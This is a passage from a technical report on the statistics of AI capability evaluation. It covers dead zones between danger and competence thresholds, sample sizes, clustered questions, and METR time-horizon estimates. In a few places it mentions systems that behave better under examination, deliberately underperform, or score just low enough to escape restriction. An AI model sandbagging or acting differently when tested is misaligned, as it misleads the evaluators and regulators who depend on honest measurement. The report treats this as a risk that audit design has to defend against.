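deVadoss proposes a formal alternative for AI deployments in general. A certificate would cover one fixed version of a system, for a stated mix of work, and would require the upper bound on its failure rate to stay below a limit. This is the same as requiring a lower bound on its success rate. The certificate would lapse after a set period or if the developer changed the system. To stop the system from behaving better under examination, auditors would secretly choose a random sample of its real tasks in advance and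 grade them afterwards. deVadoss has tested the scheme only in simulations, and it needs real tasks to sample, so an agent would have to start work before it could earn a certificate. A company could meet that condition by having people approve the agent's actions while auditors collect the evidence.

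## How measurement noise sets the width of the dead zone

Suppose that elicitation is perfect and that the system honestly earns every point on the test. Sampling noise is then the only reason to doubt a score, and each margin is 1.645 standard errors. The dead zone is as wide as the two margins together minus the threshold gap, so

width = 2 × 1.645 × s − G,

where s is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a score and the true capability. A negative answer gives the width of the clear band.

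On a test that marks each answer right or wrong, s = √(x(100 − x)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula by assuming that the questions are independent random draws from a much larger pool. Real tests often violate that assumption, which can make the dead zone far wider, but independent questions are the simplest case to work through.

### A system in the middle of the gap

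In the running example, T_C is 50 and T_D is 60. For a system near 55, a 100-question test has a standard error of about 5 points and margins of 8.2 points. The restriction starts at a score of 51.8 (60 − 8.2) and the permission at 58.2 (50 + 8.2), so the dead zone is 6.4 points wide.

A system with a true capability of 55 should get the permission and no restriction, but it lands in the dead zone 48% of the time. (This treats the score as continuous. Scores on a real 100-question test are whole numbers, and all seven from 52 to 58 are in the dead zone, so the exact figure is about 52%.)

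The table compares this test with another that has about 619 questions, a standard error of 2 points, and a clear band 3.4 points wide.

| True capability | 100 questions: neither consequence | 100 questions: dead zone | 100 questions: permitted but restricted | 619 questions: neither consequence | 619 questions: clear band | 619 questions: permitted but restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
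| 45 | 91% | 8% | under 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 64% | 31% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 55 | 26% | 48% | 26% | 20% | 61% | 20% |
| 60 | 5% | 31% | 64% | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| 65 | under 1% | 8% | 91% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No score on the shorter test leads to the correct treatment for the system at 55, but the longer test leads to it 61% of the time.

The longer test does not improve safety for systems exactly at the thresholds. On either test, a system at 60 escapes restriction 5% of the time and a system at 50 gets the permission 5% of the time, because the margins shrink along with the noise. The extra questions help mostly with systems some distance from a threshold.

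*Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) analyses rules for approving a production process based on a sample of its output. When such a rule uses a lower confidence bound, a smaller sample likewise raises the true capability a process needs for the same chance of approval. In the running example, a system needs a true capability of 58.2 for an even chance of getting the permission when tested on 100 questions, but only 53.3 when tested on 619.

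### How many questions it takes

The dead zone closes when 3.29 standard errors equal the gap. With a ten-point gap, s has to fall to 3.04, which takes about 268 questions. The general formula is

n = (3.29 / G)² × x(100 − x).

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed to close the dead zone. A five-point gap needs about 1,070 questions, and a one-point gap needs about 26,800. If the gap is zero, as when the dangerous job and the useful job are the same, the dead zone never closes. In that case, it is 16.4 points wide with 100 questions and 1.6 points wide with 10,000.

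At 268 questions the dead zone closes, which doesn't help the system at 55 because the clear band has no width either. Evaluators need about 850 questions to give that system an 80% chance of landing in the clear band, and about 1,070 for a 90% chance. Miller recommends a similar number, at least 1,000 questions, for new tests so that they can usually detect a three-point difference between two models.

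A system closer to a threshold needs far more questions. For an 80% chance of reaching the clear band, a system at 58 needs about 3,800 and a system at 59 about 15,000. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studies how to show that a compressed model's accuracy is within, say, two points of the original's. That problem has the same structure, because the whole confidence interval has to fit between two limits, just as both bounds have to fit between T_C and T_D. Singh points out that the number of questions required grows without limit as the true value approaches either limit.

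Singh's planning formula overstates the chance of success for a system in the middle. In the running example, the formula gives 612 questions for an 80% chance of success. The actual chance would be 60%, because the formula accounts for a miss on only one side, and a system in the middle can miss on either side.

Many tests are much shorter than this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several that evaluators use on advanced models, including SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 tasks, and MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions. If a system solved 55% of the tasks and the tasks were independent, 500 tasks would give a clear band of 2.7 points, and 75 would give a dead zone of 8.9 points. Good tasks are also expensive. One set of 510 labelled contracts cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 each.

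Even a thousand-question test is fairly imprecise by the standards of legal metrology. In one scheme that OIML describes, inspectors may ignore measurement uncertainty when they check an instrument only if the standard uncertainty is at most a twelfth of the permitted interval. For a ten-point gap, a test would need a standard error of at most 0.83 points to meet that standard, which would take about 3,600 questions.

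*AusClinBench* (2026) tests language models against current Australian clinical policy and sets a threshold of 95%. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of 137 questions right, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. Because the interval includes the threshold, the verdict was "undecided". If 95% were both the competence threshold and the danger threshold, this result would be in the dead zone. At the same score, the test would need about 350 questions to put the whole interval below 95%. Before a correction to the answer key, it would have needed about 205.

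*AusClinBench* also gives two reasons the error rate can be higher than it looks. The top model's score is the highest of 28 noisy scores, so it is more likely than the others to be high by luck. And developers who keep adding questions and checking again, with no maximum set in advance, get extra chances to reach a wrong verdict. Evaluators who test a system for longer to get it out of the dead zone should therefore set the number of questions beforehand or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

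### When the normal approximation fails

The factor of 1.645 assumes that scores follow a bell curve around the true capability. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests where the true value was known and found that standard 95% intervals from 100 questions missed it 7.5% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

This has little effect on the dead zone in the running example. The simulated systems' success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so most were away from the ends, where the usual formula is least accurate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which handles small samples better. On 100 questions, the one-sided Wilson bounds put the dead zone between 51.9 and 58.2, almost exactly where it was before.

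### Questions that stand or fall together

Suppose a coding test has five questions about each program. A system that understands a program will tend to answer all five correctly, and one that misreads it may miss them all, so evaluators learn less from the second question about a program than from the first.

Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the answers within a group are unrelated and 1 if they always stand or fall together. For n questions in groups of m, the number of independent questions that would carry the same information is

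effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The quantity in brackets is called the design effect. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, it is 3, so evaluators need about 804 questions instead of 268 to close the dead zone. A 100-question test with this design effect is only as precise as a test of 33 independent questions. Its standard error is 8.6 points, and the dead zone is 18.3 points wide, from 45.8 to 64.2. The system at 55 falls in the dead zone 71% of the time.

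Evaluators who overlook the grouping will calculate a dead zone of only 6.4 points. This looks better but is less safe, because their margins of 8.2 points are too small for the real noise, and a system exactly at the danger threshold goes unrestricted about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

The formula also assumes groups of equal size. If sizes vary, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that m should be the average group size weighted by the number of questions in each group. For example, if half the programs on a test have one question and half have nine, the ordinary average is still five, but the weighted average is (1² + 9²) / (1 + 9) = 8.2. The design effect then rises from 3 to 4.6, and the number of questions needed rises to about 1,230.

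In practice, evaluators don't need to know ρ in advance. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that estimates the overlap from the answers themselves:

clustered s = √( s² + (1/n²) × sum over pairs of (score₁ − mean)(score₂ − mean) ).

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a system tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises. If the answers are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays about the same. The method would also help with the erratic hider described earlier, whose failures came in batches.

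Miller applied the correction for grouped questions to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test is only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The standard error almost doubled on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems translated into ten languages, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Evaluators therefore have to calculate the correction for each test, because they can't tell how much information they have lost just from knowing that the questions are grouped.

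Correlation between questions can greatly widen the dead zone. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether language models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, and it averages about 45 questions for each rule that an engineer might apply. The average correlation between questions from the same rule is 0.896, so the design effect is about 40. The benchmark's thousands of questions therefore carry about as much information as 130 independent ones, and each rule provides little more information than a single question. A correct confidence interval is about six times as wide as one that treats all the questions as independent. In the running example, 130 independent questions would leave a dead zone of 4.4 points.

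Adding questions about the same few programs eventually stops narrowing the dead zone. Suppose a test draws on 20 programs, and answers to questions about the same program have a correlation of only 0.1. The standard error can't fall below 3.5 points however many questions evaluators write, so a dead zone of at least 1.6 points remains. They need at least 27 programs to close it.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the clustered formula also gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. They suggest Bayesian models that represent the groups explicitly. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, makes the clustered calculation easy, but it can't make up for having too few groups.

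The correlation can also change with the level of performance. Noonan found that 1,000 rows from a collection of documents carried as much information as roughly 217 independent observations about a cut-off at the median, and roughly 621 about one at the 95th percentile. Evaluators should probably be wary of applying a weak model's effective sample size to a strong one, although on *DiagnosticIQ* the correlation barely varied across 30 models, from 0.872 to 0.914.

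### Repeated attempts and the wider pool

Miller separates the variance of a score into a component from the choice of questions and a component from the system's inconsistency on any given question. Running the same questions again reduces only the variance from inconsistency.

In Miller's example, the system's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, and two thirds of the variance comes from inconsistent answers to the same question. A second attempt at each of 100 questions would reduce the standard error from 5 points to 4.1, and unlimited attempts would reduce it to 2.9, just enough to close the dead zone. Real systems can be more consistent, as the office tasks described earlier showed, and repeated attempts then reduce the error less.

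The remaining noise depends on which accuracy evaluators are estimating. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A permission covers future tasks, so the wider population is the right target, and its standard error is still 2.9 points even with unlimited attempts at Miller's 100 questions. Those attempts would give the benchmark accuracy exactly. If evaluators therefore used a standard error of zero in the width formula, they would find a clear band of ten points, but they would be ignoring the uncertainty about future tasks.

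NIST also used results from 22 language models to fit statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. These statistical models gave narrower intervals for the wider population than simple averages did. They rely on more assumptions, which evaluators would have to defend before using the narrower interval to lift a restriction.

### What more questions cannot remove

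So far, the elicitation allowance and the reliability discount have been zero. If the allowance is 8 points and the discount is 5, the formula becomes

width = 3.29s + 8 + 5 − G.

With a ten-point gap, the dead zone is still 3 points wide when the measurement noise s is zero, because the restriction starts at 52 and the permission at 55. Adding questions to the test can't shrink it below 3 points. On a 100-question test, the dead zone is 19.4 points wide, from 43.8 to 63.2.

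A longer test is slightly worse for a system whose scores average 53.5. With 100 questions, the system has a 95% chance of landing in the dead zone, and that chance approaches 100% as questions are added, because its average lies between the two permanent cut-offs. Systems whose averages are further from 53.5 benefit from a longer test.

The margins are added in full because the allowance covers weak elicitation, which only lowers the score. Measurement laboratories often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, since two large errors seldom coincide. That method would reduce the 19.4 points to 11.1, but it would be reasonable only if the error covered by the allowance were as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The floor of 3 points would remain even then, because unlimited questions leave no sampling error to combine.

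Treating a systematic error as an extreme case of grouping is one way to understand the floor. If a faulty tool or a decision to underperform affects every answer, the whole test is a single group for that error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar argument about models that realise they are under test. If such a model then follows a single strategy, all its answers together can't provide more evidence about the model than the strategy itself does.

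Reversing the thresholds, so that danger begins at 50 and competence at 60, also leaves the permanent ten-point dead zone described earlier. A standard error of 5 widens the zone to 26.4 points, and it then runs from 41.8 to 68.2.

The mistakes happen in the extra 16.4 points. A system at 45 is harmless and not yet competent, but 74% of the time it falls in the dead zone and is needlessly restricted. A system at 65 is dangerous and competent, so it should get both the restriction and the permission, but it is wrongly refused the permission, also 74% of the time. A system at 55 falls in the dead zone 99% of the time, which is correct.

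The table gives the width in each case, using the same standard errors throughout. The last two columns show dead zones.

| Questions | Standard error | Ten-point gap, noise only | Ten-point gap, with allowance and discount | Danger ten points before competence, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | Dead zone of 6.4 | 19.4 | 26.4 |
| 268 | 3.04 | Neither zone | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| 619 | 2 | Clear band of 3.4 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
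| 9,900 | 0.5 | Clear band of 8.4 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| No limit | 0 | Clear band of 10 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Going from 100 questions to 619 narrows the dead zone by about ten points in every column, while the next 9,300 questions narrow it by only about five. After that, evaluators with a nonzero allowance would do better to spend their money on elicitation. If the thresholds are reversed and the allowance and discount also apply, the dead zone cannot be narrower than 23 points.

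### Separate tests for danger and competence

A single scale is convenient, but a developer might well use a hacking test to decide whether to restrict a system and a coding test to decide whether to trust it. Each system then has two scores, which give its position on a plane with danger on one axis and competence on the other.

The dead zone is now the corner of that plane where the danger score is at least T_D − a and the competence score is below T_C + b. It no longer has a single width, because the two scores are on different scales and the difference between the thresholds has no meaning. Part of the corner would exist even with perfect measurement, since a system that scores 90 for danger and 20 for competence should be restricted and should not be trusted. Noise extends the corner by the margin on each test, which is a for danger and b for competence.

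Suppose a system has a true danger score of 58, below the threshold of 60, and a true competence score of 54, above the threshold of 50. If the standard error is 5 on each test, the measured danger score reaches 51.8, and so triggers the restriction, 89% of the time. The measured competence score falls short of the 58.2 needed for trust about 80% of the time. If the errors on the two tests are independent, the system is both restricted and untrusted about 72% of the time.

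The errors may not be independent. A badly configured set of tools or an unlucky choice of programs that appear in both tests could lower both scores. The table shows the two extremes, with percentages rounded.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Errors always move together | Errors always move in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted without permission | 72% | 69% | 80% |
| Permitted but restricted | 18% | 20% | 9% |
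| Neither | 9% | 11% | 0% |
| Permitted and unrestricted | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Correlation between the errors in the two scores makes little difference here. The dead zone requires a fairly high danger score and a fairly low competence score, so errors that push both scores the same way make it less likely. Errors in opposite directions are harder to explain, though they could arise if a system had to divide a fixed computing budget between the two tests.

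Chemists face a harder version of the problem when a product has to meet limits on several ingredients. Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues (2020) show in the *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* that the total risk of a wrong decision grows with the number of ingredients and can be significant even when the risk for each ingredient is acceptable. They also warn that the effect of correlation on the total risk is "not easily predictable".

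The same happens to AI systems that face many tests. If errors are independent across tests, a harmless system with a 10% chance of a false alarm in each of three danger categories has a 27% chance of at least one restriction. A competent system with a 90% chance of passing each of the five tests required for a permission has only a 59% chance of getting it. Each added test makes a system more likely to end up in the dead zone.

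Getting the system at 58 and 54 out of the dead zone would take a lot of testing. Evaluators would need about 5,200 independent hacking tasks for a 90% chance of the right decision on danger, because the system is only two points below the threshold. They would need about 1,300 coding tasks for the same chance on competence.

### How many systems fall into it

The number of systems that end up in the dead zone depends on how many are close to the threshold, as well as on the zone's width. OIML makes this point about factories, where the number of wrong decisions depends on both the production process and the measuring instrument. If a factory rarely makes items close to the limits, an inspector will seldom make a wrong decision, even with a poor instrument.

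In one of its examples, a machine makes resistors, and 90 in every 100 meet the specification. An inspector using narrow guard bands accepts 84 of the 100, including one bad one, and rejects 16, including seven good ones. With the same instrument and guard bands, the inspector would reject very few good resistors from a machine whose output stayed near the middle of the permitted range.

A dead zone is worst for AI systems in the middle of the range. The table uses the 100-question test, a dead zone of 6.4 points, and three invented populations.

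| True capabilities of the systems tested | Share that land in the dead zone |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 6% |
| Average 55, standard deviation 5 | 35% |
| Average 75, standard deviation 5 | Under 1% |

A regulator who sees few systems in the dead zone can't conclude that the test is precise. Most systems may be far from the thresholds. Some may also be avoiding the dead zone on purpose by scoring just low enough to escape the restriction.

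A leading developer releases only a few models a year, so it may care less about the share of a large population in the dead zone than about how long its own models will stay there as they improve. If their true capability on the test rose by 20 points a year, they would pass through a 6.4-point zone in about four months. Including the allowance and discount would widen the zone to 19.4 points, which would take almost a year to pass through.

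## The dead zone computed from published time-horizon measurements

METR publishes its estimates of models' time horizons with intervals, so anyone can apply the two-bound rule to them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete with 50% probability.

### From task runs to a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

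The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to its passes and failures. The equation in METR's note of March 2026 can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR gives less weight to tasks that belong to large families of similar ones, so nine related tasks count as much as three unrelated ones.

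METR computes the interval with a bootstrap. It samples task families from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times, and the 95% interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. Sampling whole families accounts for the correlation between results on related tasks.

As with the earlier office tasks, extra attempts at the same tasks add little information. Of the tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 83% of the sets of attempts at a task were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

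### Claude Opus 4.5 on two test suites

Time horizons are easiest to compare as ratios, so the margins multiply instead of adding. If U is A times the estimate and L is the estimate divided by B, the restriction starts at T_D / A and the permission at T_C × B. The cut-offs cross when A × B is larger than T_D / T_C. Since A × B is the same as U / L, a dead zone exists when

U / L > T_D / T_C.

This is the earlier width formula in logarithms.

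Suppose the competence threshold for a permission is a horizon of 2 hours and the danger threshold for a restriction is 16 hours. These thresholds are illustrative and are not METR's. On METR's first suite, which had 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The upper bound, about 21 hours, is above the danger threshold, and the lower bound is ten minutes below the competence threshold, so the model is in the dead zone.

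On the January suite, METR estimated the same model's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 minutes (nearly 3 hours) to 729 minutes (about 12 hours). This puts the model in the clear band. It gained the permission and lost the restriction because the measurement improved, even though its estimated horizon rose by only 11%.

If the thresholds are 4 and 8 hours instead, Opus 4.5 is in the dead zone on both suites. These thresholds are a factor of two apart, and every model in the table has bounds farther apart than that.

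| Model | First suite, minutes | U/L | January 2026 suite, minutes | U/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 3.4 | 60 (32–106) | 3.3 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 3.4 | 121 (74–201) | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 4.1 | 214 (117–480) | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 11.5 | 320 (170–729) | 4.3 |

A model with a wide interval falls in the dead zone only if its estimate is in the right range. Sonnet 3.7 and o3 are neither restricted nor trusted under either pair of thresholds, because their upper bounds are below 4 hours. The ratio of GPT-5's upper bound to its lower bound did not change between task suites, but its estimate rose by 55%. With thresholds of 4 and 8 hours, this increase moves GPT-5 into the dead zone, because its new upper bound is exactly 8 hours.

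With those thresholds and the January margins for Opus 4.5, the dead zone runs from about 211 to 452 minutes, a little more than one doubling. In METR's January data, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, so leading models would take almost five months to pass through it.

The first-suite verdict for Opus 4.5 depends on the confidence level. METR's intervals leave out 2.5% at each end, while the bounds used so far in this report leave out 5%. Narrowing METR's interval to match, on a logarithmic scale, gives bounds of roughly 128 and 1,000 minutes. With thresholds of 2 and 16 hours, the model would then be permitted but restricted. The other three verdicts on Opus 4.5 would stay the same.

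### When a model runs out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The first suite had only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, and the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. The January suite has 31 such tasks, which cut that factor to 2.3. The ratio of the estimate to the lower bound fell less, from 2.6 to 1.9.

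The improvement disappeared with the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12, so U/L is about 13. Compared with Opus 4.5, the lower bound rose by a factor of about 1.8 and the upper bound by a factor of about 5.4. These factors are approximate because METR corrected its method in March, after it published the Opus 4.5 figures.

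None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, so the upper bound of 66 hours comes from extending the curve far beyond the data. Some bootstrap samples will contain few of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, and in those the curve doesn't drop to 50% success until well past the longest task. The lower bound is better supported because the suite has many tasks of about that length or shorter. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

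Opus 4.6 is not in the dead zone with either pair of thresholds. Its lower bound of 5 hours qualifies it for the permission, and its upper bound triggers the restriction. But if the thresholds were 8 and 64 hours, the same ratio as 2 and 16, it would be in the dead zone, restricted without the permission. The ceiling effect therefore does the most harm when both thresholds are near the limit of the test. It can also cause needless restrictions, since evaluators might be unable to show that a model with a true horizon of 8 hours was below 16.

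METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the model as completing some tasks of roughly 16 hours. If the threshold T_D is 16 hours or more, a test with this limit can't give a model of that strength a credible upper bound below T_D, so the rule restricts it by default. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

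In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that Mythos had exhausted the suite only at 50% success, and that plenty of headroom remained at 80%. That headroom suggests the suite could still measure competence at the stricter standard, but it doesn't help with the upper bound if a 50% chance of success is enough to be dangerous.

### The November 2026 suite

METR published results from a new suite of tasks on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the press article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish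 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's estimate alone is above a danger threshold of 8 or 16 hours, so the rule would restrict it however precise the measurement was. Under either pair of thresholds, the rule would also grant it the permission if its lower bound were above 4 hours, which it would be unless the interval were very wide.

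The width of the band between the bounds depends on U/L, so the week-long figure doesn't show whether the band has narrowed. Longer tasks should help narrow it, as they did with Opus 4.5, by adding failures that constrain the fitted curve. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January suite and estimated the rest. Week-long tasks are even harder to time, so adding them can also make the suite's task lengths less certain.

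Models looked less competent on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. A laboratory that judged danger by horizons on checkable tasks and competence by this design task would restrict a model like Astra and also refuse it the job. Both decisions could be correct, because they rest on separate tests.

### Errors outside the intervals

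METR's bootstrap covers the choice of tasks and random variation between attempts, but it treats the human completion times as exact and assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape. It also includes no elicitation allowance or reliability discount.

METR found a small elicitation effect when it changed the software that runs its tests. On the first suite's tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. METR thought the old software had probably brought out slightly stronger performance. On the new tasks, o3's horizons with the two versions were almost identical, at 116 and 119 minutes, so the effect may not be stable.

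The March note describes a mistake that made the fitted curves slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January figures for Opus 4.5 predate this correction, but lowering both ends of its interval by 20% gives 136 to 583 minutes, which doesn't change either verdict.

METR also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by as much as 35%. Excluding publicly available tasks had an even larger effect on Opus 4.6, reducing its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few AI research problems. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspected that the drop simply showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

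A cautious evaluator might still use every task for the upper bound and only the private ones for the lower bound. If the lower bound fell by the same 40% as the estimate, it would be 3 hours. Opus 4.6 would then lose a permission that requires a lower bound of 4 hours while remaining restricted, putting it in the dead zone.

Measurements of how long tasks take people are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of the times from individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are probably overestimated, for the same reason that the top scorer on a noisy test has probably been lucky. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. If a model's horizon is overestimated,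 the rule will both restrict and trust the model too readily.

METR found that most reasonable changes to its analysis left the estimates inside the published intervals, which are very wide. These errors therefore matter most when a bound is close to a threshold, as it was for Opus 4.5 on the first suite.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new estimates for some GPT-4-era models fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

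Thresholds of 4 and 15 minutes would thus look far apart but separate systems of very similar ability. Thresholds in hours avoid that flat stretch, and for the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might level off again, or rise more steeply, among tasks longer than those in the suite they analysed. An eightfold ratio between thresholds in weeks might therefore reflect a different gap in ability than the same ratio in hours.

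*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizon intervals by 14%. If the 14% applies to their width on a logarithmic scale, U/L for Opus 4.5 on the January suite rises from 4.3 to about 5.3, which still leaves a clear band between 2 and 16 hours.

A systematic error is more serious. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for this error in either direction widens the bounds for Opus 4.5 to 74 and 1,677 minutes. U/L is then almost 23, and the model again falls in the dead zone with thresholds of 2 and 16 hours.

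Evaluators can avoid this particular error by defining the thresholds in terms of the test instead of real working hours. For example, they could set T_C at the measured horizon of an older model that had proved reliable in the job. An error that multiplied every horizon by 2.3 would then multiply the threshold by 2.3 too, and cancel out. ErnestScribbler's analysis supports the view that comparisons between models are more robust than the horizons themselves. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

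### Danger at 50% success, competence at 80%

So far, both thresholds have used the 50% horizon. A single success may be enough to cause harm, but delegated work needs reliability, so it makes sense to judge danger by the 50% horizon and competence by a stricter one, such as the 80% horizon.

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The shallower the curve, the further apart the two horizons are. *tdko's shortform* gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. For o3, they were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6.

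Using the 80% horizon for competence and the 50% horizon for danger multiplies the existing uncertainty. If GPT-5's 80% horizon has the same lower margin as its 50% horizon on the first suite, a factor of about two, the lower bound for competence is about 12 minutes, while the upper bound for danger is still 281 minutes. The thresholds would then have to be a factor of about 23 apart to leave a clear band, compared with about 4 when both use the 50% horizon.

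The stricter standard can also put the trust threshold above the danger threshold. For a model with GPT-5's ratio of 50% horizon to 80% horizon, completing 2-hour tasks 80% of the time requires a 50% horizon of about 11 hours, which is not far below a danger threshold of 16 hours. Opus 4.6 had a shallower curve, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. At a ratio of ten, a model would need a 50% horizon of 20 hours to be trusted with 2-hour tasks, which is above the danger threshold. Some dead zone would then remain even with perfect measurement. Opus 4.6 as measured would be in the dead zone, because its estimated 80% horizon was below 2 hours and the upper bound on its 50% horizon was 66 hours.

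Part of that tenfold ratio comes from the shape of the curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and fitting a logistic curve to those failures makes it shallower throughout. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, which reduced the ratio to about four.

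This is awkward for the two-bound rule, because a strictly better performance lowered the score used to judge danger. The fit can also distort the measure of competence. METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on tasks it seldom solves, since two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. A rule that assumes full effort gives the highest score needs a more flexible curve, or at least a separate check on each part of it. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, which would be enough to change almost any verdict about competence.

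Performance on real work may be lower still. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours on METR's tasks. Naam finds 80% success only on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, using data the two companies released about their internal work. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

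These figures aren't directly comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. But a tenth of 4 hours is still 24 minutes, which is longer than either company's figure. A customer who set T_C at 2 hours of an experienced employee's work would refuse the permission on this evidence, while a regulator using the 50% horizon on METR's tasks could reasonably impose the restriction.

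## Ways to narrow the dead zone, and what each gives up

METR moved Claude Opus 4.5 out of the dead zone, with thresholds of 2 and 16 hours, by building a larger task suite. Better measurement is the obvious remedy, but it is slow and expensive, and evaluators have other options. On the percentage scale, the formula from earlier shows what there is to work with:

width = 3.29s + elicitation allowance + reliability discount − G.

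Every way of reducing this width makes some mistake or some kind of gaming more likely.

### Testing again

A developer whose agent lands in the dead zone may ask for another test. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a standard on checking products against limits, recommends testing in two stages because a second stage helps good products that lie close to a limit. In the running example, a system with a true capability of 55 has a 29% chance of landing in the clear band on a 400-question test. If evaluators add 400 new questions whenever the result is unfavourable and use the combined score, that chance rises to about 80%.

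The standard warns that a second stage also makes a bad product slightly more likely to pass. A system exactly at the danger threshold now has two chances to avoid restriction by chance error, so it goes unrestricted up to 8% of the time instead of 5%. Evaluators can bring this back to 5% by widening each margin from 1.645 standard errors to about 1.88.

Some results will still be inconclusive after the second stage. ISO gives no rule for handling them, but under the two-bound rule they count against the system.

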